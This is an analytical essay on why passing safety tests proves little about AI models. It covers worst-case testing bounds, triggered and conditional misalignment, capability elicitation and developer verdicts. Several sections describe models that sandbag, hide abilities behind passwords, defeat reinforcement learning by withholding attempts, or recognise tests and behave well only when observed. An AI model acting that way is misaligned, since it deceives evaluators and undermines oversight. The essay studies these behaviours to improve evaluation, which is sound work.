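Suppose an evaluator chooses inputs by a fixed rule. As long as every test passes, the rule gives the same next input whichever program is being tested, so the tested inputs form a fixed list of at most $T$. Each input on the list has a probability of about $201/2^{40}$ of lying in the hidden interval, so the chance that at least one does is at most about $201T/2^{40}$. This is no more than one quarter if $T$ is at most $2^{38}/201$, or about 1.37 billion.

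When every test passes, the evaluator has to name a number. If it is above 100, it is wrong for the program that never fails, which comes up half the time. If it is 100 or less, it is wrong for a program with 201 failures whenever the tests miss the interval, which happens with probability at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$. Either way, the probability of error is at least $3/8$, which is more than the permitted $1/3$. Choosing tests at random does no better, because it amounts to picking a fixed rule at random. Since the average chance of error over these programs is at least $3/8$, it must be at least that high for some particular program.

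That program fits on one line. It only has to check whether the input lies between $a$ and $a+200$, where $a$ is a single 40-bit number. By the theorem, more than a billion queries are not enough even against a program this simple. This strengthens the standard argument against proof by passing tests, which is that some other model could pass the same tests and fail the next one. Without the theorem, one could reply that such a model would have to be bizarrely complicated.

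(Forty bits is only five characters of text, and at a billion tests a second an evaluator could try all 1.1 trillion inputs in 18 minutes. With twenty characters, the theorem rules out success with up to about $1.8 \times 10^{45}$ queries.)

Averages can still be estimated with few tests. A program that fails on 201 of $2^{40}$ inputs has a failure rate of one in 5.5 billion, so an estimate of zero is almost exactly right. By the $3/n$ rule, 1.37 billion passes on random inputs put the rate below about one in 460 million, which is true of both programs. The difference between the programs hardly matters if users choose inputs at random, but someone who knows $a$ can make the flawed program fail every time.

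Some classes of program are much easier to test, and Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example. A parity program has a fixed set of bit positions and fails on an input if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. If the set is empty, the program never fails. Otherwise it fails on exactly half of all inputs, because each input can be paired with the one that differs from it only at a chosen position in the set, and the program fails on exactly one input in each pair. A flawed parity program therefore has only about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. The evaluator can even prove that a parity program never fails by testing the 40 inputs that contain a single 1.

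Parity programs are no simpler than interval programs, but they are easy to test because they can't fail on only a few inputs. If an evaluator can assume that any faulty model fails on at least a share $s$ of inputs, then passing tests on about $3/s$ random inputs is enough for 95% confidence that the model has no faults. The share $s$ is one half for parity and one in 5.5 billion for the hidden interval.

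A different kind of structure can help after testing has ended. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes how a function treats one input, the trigger, while leaving the function the same almost everywhere else. A defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. If the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, the defender's chances depend essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions can sort into two groups in every possible way. For intervals it is only 2, because no interval contains two numbers but not a number between them. A defender could therefore usually recognise an input from a hidden interval when it arrives during use, even though no feasible amount of testing would have found it beforehand.

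### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

Evaluators often have to draw conclusions about an environment they cannot sample from. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the examples of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in tests but goes to an owner in a snowy region, and a language model whose test set contains few abusive prompts but whose users are often abusive. In both, the tests underrepresent conditions that are common in use, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

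Srivastava reuses some of the letters above with new meanings. *Triggers* are the inputs on which the unsafe model misbehaves. They make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of inputs in use, and $m$ is now the number of tests. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the average harm on triggers minus the average harm on other inputs.

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs are triggers, $m$ independent tests all miss them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an evaluator needs 1,000 tests on average to find the first trigger, about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

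To turn this into a bound on the evaluator's error, compare the unsafe model with a safe one that gives the same outputs on every input except triggers. In use, their average harm differs by at least $\delta L$. If no test hits a trigger, the two models produce the same record, and the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. That estimate must be wrong by at least $\delta L/2$ for one of them. If each model is equally likely to be the one under test, the evaluator makes an error of this size at least half the time, so the expected error is at least

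$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

(The bound could be twice as high. The estimate's distances from the two true values add up to at least $\delta L$, so the average of the two errors is at least $\delta L/2$.)

Suppose triggers make up one test input in 1,000 but half of all inputs in use, and $L = 0.8$. The safe and unsafe models then differ by 0.4 in average harm. The bound on the expected error is 0.09 after 100 tests, 0.037 after 1,000, and 0.005 after 3,000. Enough testing therefore works if any test inputs are triggers. But if triggers make up only one test input in a billion, the bound is still almost 0.1 after a million tests.

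Much of this difficulty comes from not knowing what users do. An evaluator who knew both distributions could reuse the test results by the method of weights, giving each trigger a weight of $\delta/\varepsilon = 500$. The mean square of the weights would be about 250, so this would take roughly 250 times as many tests as sampling from use directly. But the same evaluator could test the car in snow instead.

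A natural objection is that evaluators don't have to draw their tests at random, and can follow up anything that looks odd. Srivastava also gives a bound for evaluators who choose each input in the light of earlier results. In this construction, the trigger set is random, and every possible input belongs to it with probability $\varepsilon$. Whatever input the evaluator picks next, its chance of being a trigger is $\varepsilon$ as long as no trigger has turned up, so the chance of hitting one in $m$ tests is at most $m\varepsilon$. The resulting bound on the expected error is

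$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound contains $\varepsilon$ where the earlier one has $\delta$, which makes it far weaker. With the same numbers and 100 tests, it is 0.00018 instead of 0.09. A random trigger set makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs on average. Because the set is drawn independently of how people use the model, it also makes up an average share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in use, so the average difference in harm between the safe and unsafe models is only $\varepsilon L$.

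The smaller gap depends on fixing the pattern of use before drawing the triggers. If the pattern may depend on where the triggers are, and the evaluator knows nothing about the pattern, the same steps give a bound of $\delta L/4 \times (1-m\varepsilon)$. The driving of the owner in the snowy region fits this case, even though the owner knows nothing about the car's weaknesses. So being free to choose tests helps an evaluator little without some idea of where the model will be used.

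Srivastava obtains the larger gap in a different way. If standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions hold, no evaluator with realistic computing power can distinguish certain models from safe ones, even though every input those models receive in use is a trigger. This assumes that the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs and can't run the secret calculation the model uses to recognise a trigger.

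### A claim about looking inside the model

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a positive result for evaluators who can see a model's internal activity. The evaluator has a *probe*, a program that reads this activity and flags inputs as triggers. Its sensitivity is the share of triggers it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the harm in use to any desired accuracy, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are. If the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the theorem requires about 62,000 samples from use and as many from tests for a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

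The proof contains an error that matters most when triggers are rare. Because the probe makes mistakes, the flagged inputs are a mixture of triggers and false alarms, and Srivastava gives a formula that is meant to recover the average harm on triggers, $\ell_1$, and on other inputs, $\ell_0$. Suppose one input in ten is a trigger. Out of 1,000 inputs, the probe flags 90 of the 100 triggers and 90 of the 900 others. The average harm among flagged inputs is then $0.5\ell_1 + 0.5\ell_0$. Among the 820 unflagged inputs, of which 10 are triggers, it is about $0.012\ell_1 + 0.988\ell_0$. The formula for the harm on triggers gives

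$$\frac{0.9\,(0.5\ell_1 + 0.5\ell_0) - 0.1\,(0.012\ell_1 + 0.988\ell_0)}{0.8} \approx 0.56\ell_1 + 0.44\ell_0,$$

when the right answer is $\ell_1$. The matching formula for other inputs is also wrong. If triggers always cause harm and other inputs never do, the true average harm is 0.1, but combining the two formulas as Srivastava does gives about 0.012. More samples don't help, because the estimate settles on the wrong number.

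The formula leaves out the shares of flagged and unflagged inputs, here 0.18 and 0.82, although the step meant to verify it multiplies the two averages by them. With these factors included, the numerator is $0.08\ell_1$, so the evaluator has to divide by 0.08, which is the trigger share times 0.8, instead of by 0.8. This corrects the formula, but the division also magnifies random errors, especially when triggers are rare.

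The evaluator in this theorem also receives samples of what users send, which the black-box evaluator in the other theorems does not. With those samples, the evaluator can estimate average harm without a probe, by running the model on them, scoring the outputs and taking the average. About 740 samples give the same margin and confidence. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing what users send, but not what looking inside the model would add.

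Other work uses a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that if a probability is far below $1/n$, the average of $n$ samples is almost always zero, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to estimate probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by dividing one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method starts with typical patterns of internal activity and keeps those that come closest to producing the output. It then makes small random changes to these, keeps the closest again, and repeats until some patterns produce the output. If one pattern in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is $10^{-9}$.

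Parulekar and Liu tested this on transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with one, two or four layers, and the event was always a particular token becoming the model's top choice. The changes to the patterns follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activity, so the estimate is biased if real activity follows a different one. The method also needs near misses to guide its search. The interval program provides none, because its output just outside the interval is the same as its output a billion inputs away. An older method that they used for comparison tends to overestimate, which they point out may be better for a cautious safety audit than underestimating.

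### Do trained models resemble the worst case?

Developers don't choose a random interval for a model to fail on when they train it. Srivastava accepts that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. If training rules out models with small hidden regions of failure, evaluators can learn much more from passed tests than the theorems imply.

Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained small networks on yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. They showed a network the right answers for 64 of these inputs and tested it on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the first half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the second half. The networks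 did much better when the true function was simple, because they strongly favour functions with short descriptions. When the researchers weakened this preference by changing how the weights start out, the networks did worse on simple functions.

A preference for simplicity makes tested inputs more informative about untested ones, but it doesn't rule out the hidden interval, since "fails from $a$ to $a+200$" is a short description. Another known bias helps even less. It concerns an input's sensitivity, which is the number of single bits that would change the answer if flipped. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely computes a function with at least some inputs of sensitivity zero. They argue that transformers therefore can't learn functions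 with too few such inputs. Parity has none, since flipping any bit that counts changes the answer. The 40-bit interval program has plenty, since fewer than 7,000 of its 1.1 trillion inputs have sensitivity above zero. So this bias excludes parities, which random tests can certify, but not interval programs, which random tests can't certify.

Still, training may never produce a given function, even one that is simple and easy to represent. If nothing in the training data favours an exception, the simplest function that fits the data has no exception. The reply to the theorems is therefore strongest for failures that have no cause in the data. The evidence against it comes from cases where the data did contain a cause.

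In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. On general questions unrelated to the sea, such as how to make a quick buck, the model gave no misaligned answers, meaning answers that show harmful aims or advice. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. If one prompt in 1,000 in a general test set were about fishing, and the model failed on 8.7% of those, an evaluator would need about 34,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

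In that experiment, the researchers had deliberately linked the poison to fish. In another, they mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations and did not try to create a trigger. When flawed code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as a Python string, as in the coding examples. Some models still behaved this way after further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The researchers describe their experiments as small and artificial. But real training sets also mix a few bad examples with many good ones, and here such a mix was enough to produce failures that rarely appear on standard tests.

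*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made four small models behave worse on related questions, even though the training examples showed good behaviour. The effect was mostly confined to the subject of the training data. In one model, training on privacy examples raised the rate of misaligned answers about privacy to 31.2%, while training on safety examples raised it only to 13%. An evaluator who used only general questions could easily miss this effect.

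A released model may show something similar. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when its instructions contained no political terms. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions included the irrelevant detail that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to do this, and suggests that it is a side effect of training on political values. The company compared 121 combinations of words, with 250 answers for each, so chance probably exaggerates its most striking figure. But it found statistically significant effects for several terms, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

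Developers can also create a gap between behaviour on tested and untested inputs by training on cases that resemble a test. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its evaluations. The model then misbehaved less often in that evaluation but not in separate automated audits, so passing the evaluation had become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. By contrast, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved behaviour in situations very unlike the training material. How far an evaluator can generalise from a good result therefore depends partly on how the developer achieved it.

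For ordinary mistakes, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of how much success on one prompt tells us about similar prompts. (Kelly here is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not the learning theorist Kevin Kelly.) The paper tested 18 models on 136 families of easy questions, each with four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They got all 16 tries right, four for each variant, in an average of 85.8% of families. If every try had an independent 97% chance of being right, this figure would be only 61%. The errors therefore cluster in certain families, so success on one variant is evidence of success on the others. It doesn't guarantee success, even when the variants differ only in a name or the layout of a picture. The researchers selected prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the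 figures don't describe typical questions.

Clustering gives evaluators an advantage that they don't have in the worst-case theorems. The hidden interval could be anywhere, but the failures that Dubiński and colleagues found were close to something in the training data, and they found them by writing test prompts that resembled those data. A developer has the training data and can search in the same way. An outside evaluator without access to the data has to guess the triggers, as CrowdStrike did with political terms, and a clean result then covers only those guesses.

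## Showing that a capability is absent

To find out what a model can do, an evaluator has to guess more than the right prompts. A model that fails a hacking task on every prompt may succeed with a better code editor, a larger token budget or some fine-tuning. These are all forms of elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping a model so that it shows what it can do. A model can do X if at least one elicitation method gets it to do X, so claiming that it cannot do X means claiming that no method does.

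One success proves that a model has a capability. The claim that no elicitation method brings out the capability resembles the claim that no prompt causes a failure. Testing would eventually refute that claim if it were false, because every prompt appears somewhere on the evaluator's list. Elicitation methods are harder to list, although an evaluator with unlimited time could make a start. A scaffold (the software around an agent) is a program, and a set of fine-tuning examples is a file, so the evaluator could go through all programs and files in order of length, as with prompts.

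But that list includes a program that ignores the model and does X by itself, and a file that teaches the model X from scratch, so every model would count as able to do almost anything. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws the line informally for prompts. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. This definition leaves out what fine-tuning could add. A safety evaluator has to consider that if attackers can fine-tune the model, but there is no sharp line between bringing out an ability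 and teaching it.

The list also contains too little, because some methods depend on things that don't exist yet, such as a better search tool or a stronger model to write the prompts. Suppose a model can do X only with a tool that somebody will build in 2029. Then "no method will ever get this model to do X" is false, but no test run in 2026 can refute it. A test can refute the claim only if the claim is limited to a stated list of methods. If the list is short, the evaluator can try everything on it. For example, three prompts, four sets of tools and five token budgets make 60 set-ups.

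### Why a failed test gives no upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in terms of bounds. A model's success on a task sets a lower bound on its capabilities, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the evaluator got the best out of the model.

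The main example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the benchmark's original set-up. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. Treating 5% as a ceiling would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of twenty.

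Barnett and Thiergart also point out that models can learn from the material in front of them while they work. A model that narrowly fails at each component of a dangerous task may look safe, but it could learn what it lacks during the task.

Lower bounds need an assumption too if they extend beyond the tasks the model completed. A lookup table with the right answer to every question in the test would score 100% and be useless on any other question. Nobody thinks current models work this way, but the score alone doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem. The model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had already seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far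 better than its predecessor, which makes memorised answers a poor explanation.

Now imagine a system that recognises test questions, passes them to a weak component, and answers everything else with its full ability. It fails every test, just as an incapable model would. An evaluator who assumes that models treat test questions like any others will conclude that both systems lack the ability. A colleague who rejects that assumption will conclude nothing about either. More tests of the same kind can't settle their disagreement, because the two hypotheses predict the same results. (Whether real models can recognise tests is an empirical matter, and a separate one.)

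### Claims with a stated limit

*Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". A developer can address this criticism by making a more modest safety claim than "the model cannot do X". It can state that nobody will get the model to do X with at most 50 million tokens, a given set of tools and fine-tuning on at most 100 examples.

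Even this claim covers far more methods than anyone can try. There are more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose 100 training examples from a pool of 10,000. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the methods they tried do about as well as the best ones within the limit. They can partly check this assumption, unlike one about future inventions.

One way to check how well a method reveals hidden abilities is to test it on models that have been made to hide an ability, and count how often it succeeds. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden ability, and the method finds nothing, that estimate should fall to about 2.4%. If the method succeeds only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. Barnett and Thiergart say that failing to elicit a capability isn't, on its own, strong evidence of its absence.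 By this calculation, it can be strong evidence if the evaluator knows that the method is reliable. But that may be hard to know, because a method's record on abilities that researchers hid deliberately may be a poor guide to how well it finds abilities that nobody has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart accepted one kind of limited claim in principle. To assess misuse, evaluators don't have to find the best possible method, only to do at least as well as any attacker. A developer can help by giving them a version of the model without safety training and letting them fine-tune it. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 would miss important threats or fail to bring out a model's full ability, and they doubted that evaluators could match the resources of a hostile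 state. The limited claim also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator has found.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Greenblatt and colleagues built models for this kind of check. They fine-tuned each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding task, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with about 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the resulting score with the model's score when given the password.

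For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example carries less information. Good examples from one subject also improved performance in others. But when the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the hidden level on many tasks, however many examples the researchers used. They note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

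They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the ability in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that there were few successes to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold an ability. These models could defeat reinforcement learning by avoiding the attempts that would have earned a reward, but training on correct demonstrations soon recovered the ability. Both results favour demonstrations, but evaluators can't always get them. If a model could find a kind of software flaw unknown to humans, nobody could write a demonstration to train it on.

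In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, without being told which models were doing it. A red team prepared five models. Two performed worse on some tests unless they saw a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It correctly identified one sandbagger, but missed the other and accused all three honest models.

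The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models. That makes it hard to tell which models are sandbagging, but it matters less for finding out what a model can do, because a model whose score rises after training on one example can reach the higher score, whatever kept its first score down.

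Two successes out of two is weak evidence of how often the method works. Even if these models were a random sample of the ways models can hide abilities, the result would be compatible with a success rate of only 23%. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging didn't work either, so an evaluator needs a correct answer for the same kind of task as the one being tested.

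Evaluators with access to a model's weights can also look for hidden abilities by altering the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks (2026)* reports an experiment on attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from one token to another. The experiment recovered suppressed abilities by switching off the heads whose connections had changed the most. This barely affected performance when the model was answering honestly.

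### More tokens, more attempts and more information

A model that isn't hiding anything may also fail because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. They ran every task five times with feedback on the answers and five times without. The table shows the average gain from the extra tokens, using the largest published budget where these vary.

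| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
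| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The models behind these averages differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets and solved harder tasks, so a budget that was adequate for testing one generation may be too small to show what the next can do.

When a model's score stops rising with a larger token budget, a different test procedure may still raise it. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing. But letting a model submit several answers and counting the best one raised the share of successful runs by 14 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain came within three submissions. An evaluator who allowed one answer per run and varied only the token budget would have missed it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as a property of the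 test procedure, since other tools or another way of spending the tokens might change the result.

Feedback also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Someone attacking a computer often gets this kind of feedback automatically, because they can see whether the attack worked.

For hacking, the curves mostly hadn't levelled off. The researchers used earlier results from ten models on 71 tasks in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. At 50 million tokens per attempt, all ten were still gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. In a simulated 32-step attack on a network, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. One was the oldest, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability,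 and the other was the newest, which had already completed most of the steps.

More tokens may also be the wrong kind of help. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens? (2026)* compares different kinds of help for agents stuck partway through a task. Extra computation raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by about 13 percentage points, but it raised those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about one point or less, which could be chance. Extra information still helped the stronger models. At the 24 points in the tasks where all six models usually failed, it raised the success rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. This doesn't contradict McFadyen and colleagues, who measured whole tasks rather than what happens after an agent gets stuck. It suggests that a well-informed attacker could get past a point where an evaluator who only adds tokens would give up.

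### How developers word their verdicts

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, the ASL-3 Standard, because it "could not rule out the need" for them. They are meant to prevent the theft of the model's weights and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but its policy demanded stricter safeguards for any model that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a capability threshold. In effect, the policy put the burden of proof on showing that a capability is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present.

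In the same announcement, Anthropic still concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the ASL-3 safeguards and that Opus 4 did not need those of the next level. Such conclusions depend on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's capabilities. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

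In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross another threshold, for models that could greatly speed up AI research. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' or developers' work, so that its safety case would not depend only on the missing capability. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross" the threshold, partly because its research abilities were comparable to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. This comparison relies on the assessment of Mythos 5. If evaluators failed to bring out an ability in that model, they could have missed it in Opus 5 too.

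OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra then found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI changed its verdict to say that Astra "meets" the Critical level.

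Tests can most directly support a revision in this direction, though generalising from a few systems to "many" still required judgement. A revision in the other direction would have been harder to justify. When Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4, it said it might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but no single test result could have shown that it was.

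Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, gives several kinds of verdict on the one model underlying both. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is about replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for this second verdict and pointed out that it depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for that threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

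Anthropic called another result "inconclusive". A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but the test used simulated people and had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, a revision that concerned its models' tendencies rather than their capabilities.

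A verdict can also change because the threshold has changed. Anthropic clarified its definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Statements that a model "falls short" made before and after such a change may therefore be about different capabilities.

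## Models that recognise tests and properties that behaviour does not reveal

Suppose two models give the same results on every test an evaluator can run, but only one of them is safe in use. The evaluator's verdicts depend only on the test results and some initial assumptions, so both models get the same verdict at every stage, and the evaluator can never be right about both, however long testing continues. Choosing each test in light of earlier results doesn't help, because the same results lead to the same next test.

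The argument also covers models that answer partly at random. Testing cannot distinguish two such models if every possible record has the same probability under both. If one is safe and the other is not, an evaluator who has a 95% chance of calling the safe model safe after some number of tests has the same chance of calling the unsafe one safe.

Indistinguishable models pose a harder problem than the question of whether failures ever stop. No method answers that question for every record, but any two different complete records differ at some test, so an evaluator who had narrowed the possibilities to two would eventually find out which was right. Testing cannot decide between two indistinguishable models, even when they are the only possibilities left. The same complete record can come from a safe model or an unsafe one, so no set of records corresponds to the claim that the model is safe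 in use.

Testing can still help rule out other ways a model could be unsafe. Suppose an evaluator initially assigns a 49% probability to a model being safe, 50% to it being unsafe in a way that tests would reveal, and 1% to it being unsafe but passing every test. A long run of passes nearly eliminates the chance that the model is unsafe in a way tests would reveal. This raises the probability that it is safe towards 49/50, or 98%, but no amount of further testing can raise it above that.

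### Models that behave differently in use

Santos-Grueiro studies models that can react to signs of a test. A test procedure, such as a benchmark, lets the evaluator see a finite set of interactions. The model has access to the same interactions and may also detect a signal, $Z$, that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be a standard safety instruction or a typical way of formatting questions. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal, even if it doesn't understand what a test is. The definition covers both a model that has overfitted to the format of test questions and one that behaves well under observation to pursue something else later, because the evaluator can't tell them apart during the test.

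Each hypothesis in the theorem specifies how a model would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees finitely many interactions, that some hypotheses allow the model to react to $Z$, and that two hypotheses agree on everything in the test but differ elsewhere. It concludes that no test of this kind can tell those two apart. At every step, the model's reply has the same probability under both hypotheses, so multiplying these probabilities gives every possible record the same total probability under both.

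Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. Two hypotheses that agree throughout the test are indistinguishable by definition, and the proof never uses the assumption that models can react to $Z$. With finitely many tests, that assumption isn't needed, because a model that fails only on an untested prompt is indistinguishable from one that never fails. Evaluation awareness matters when testing continues for ever. An unending list of prompts would eventually expose a model that fails on one particular prompt, but never one that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them.

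Whether a model could recognise every test depends on what the evaluator can imitate. A language model has no source of information except its input, so if a test contains exactly the tokens the model would have received in use, it will give each possible response the same probability. It can therefore escape detection for ever only if its inputs in use contain something that the evaluator can't reproduce. An evaluator can closely imitate a chatbot's inputs by reusing real conversations. For an agent that works on the internet for hours, the evaluator would have to imitate websites, other people's replies and the consequences of whatever the agent does.

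Santos-Grueiro concludes that passing a test places a model in a class of models that all behave the same way in that test, without showing which member of the class it is. The test therefore can't settle a claim that is true of some models in the class and false of others. For example, if a model refuses certain requests when its instructions announce a test, this doesn't establish that it refuses them in general, because some models in the class may comply when no test is announced.

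In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro had two agents cross a grid with lava. Every test layout had guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the deployment layouts did. The first agent steered away from the lava in every layout. The second did so only where there were many guardrails, and otherwise took a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 9 times and the second 8 times. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. An evaluator could have exposed the second agent within a few runs by removing the guardrails, but the 100,000 test runs gave no reason to try this.

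Santos-Grueiro also built such a model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print a label for "refuse" when its instructions announced a test and a label for "comply" when they announced ordinary use. It always chose correctly on new prompts. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, and ran 1,440 test cases and 1,440 ordinary ones. The model printed neither label in two thirds of the 2,880 cases. It printed the "refuse" label in 458 test cases and 501 ordinary ones, and the "comply" label only once.

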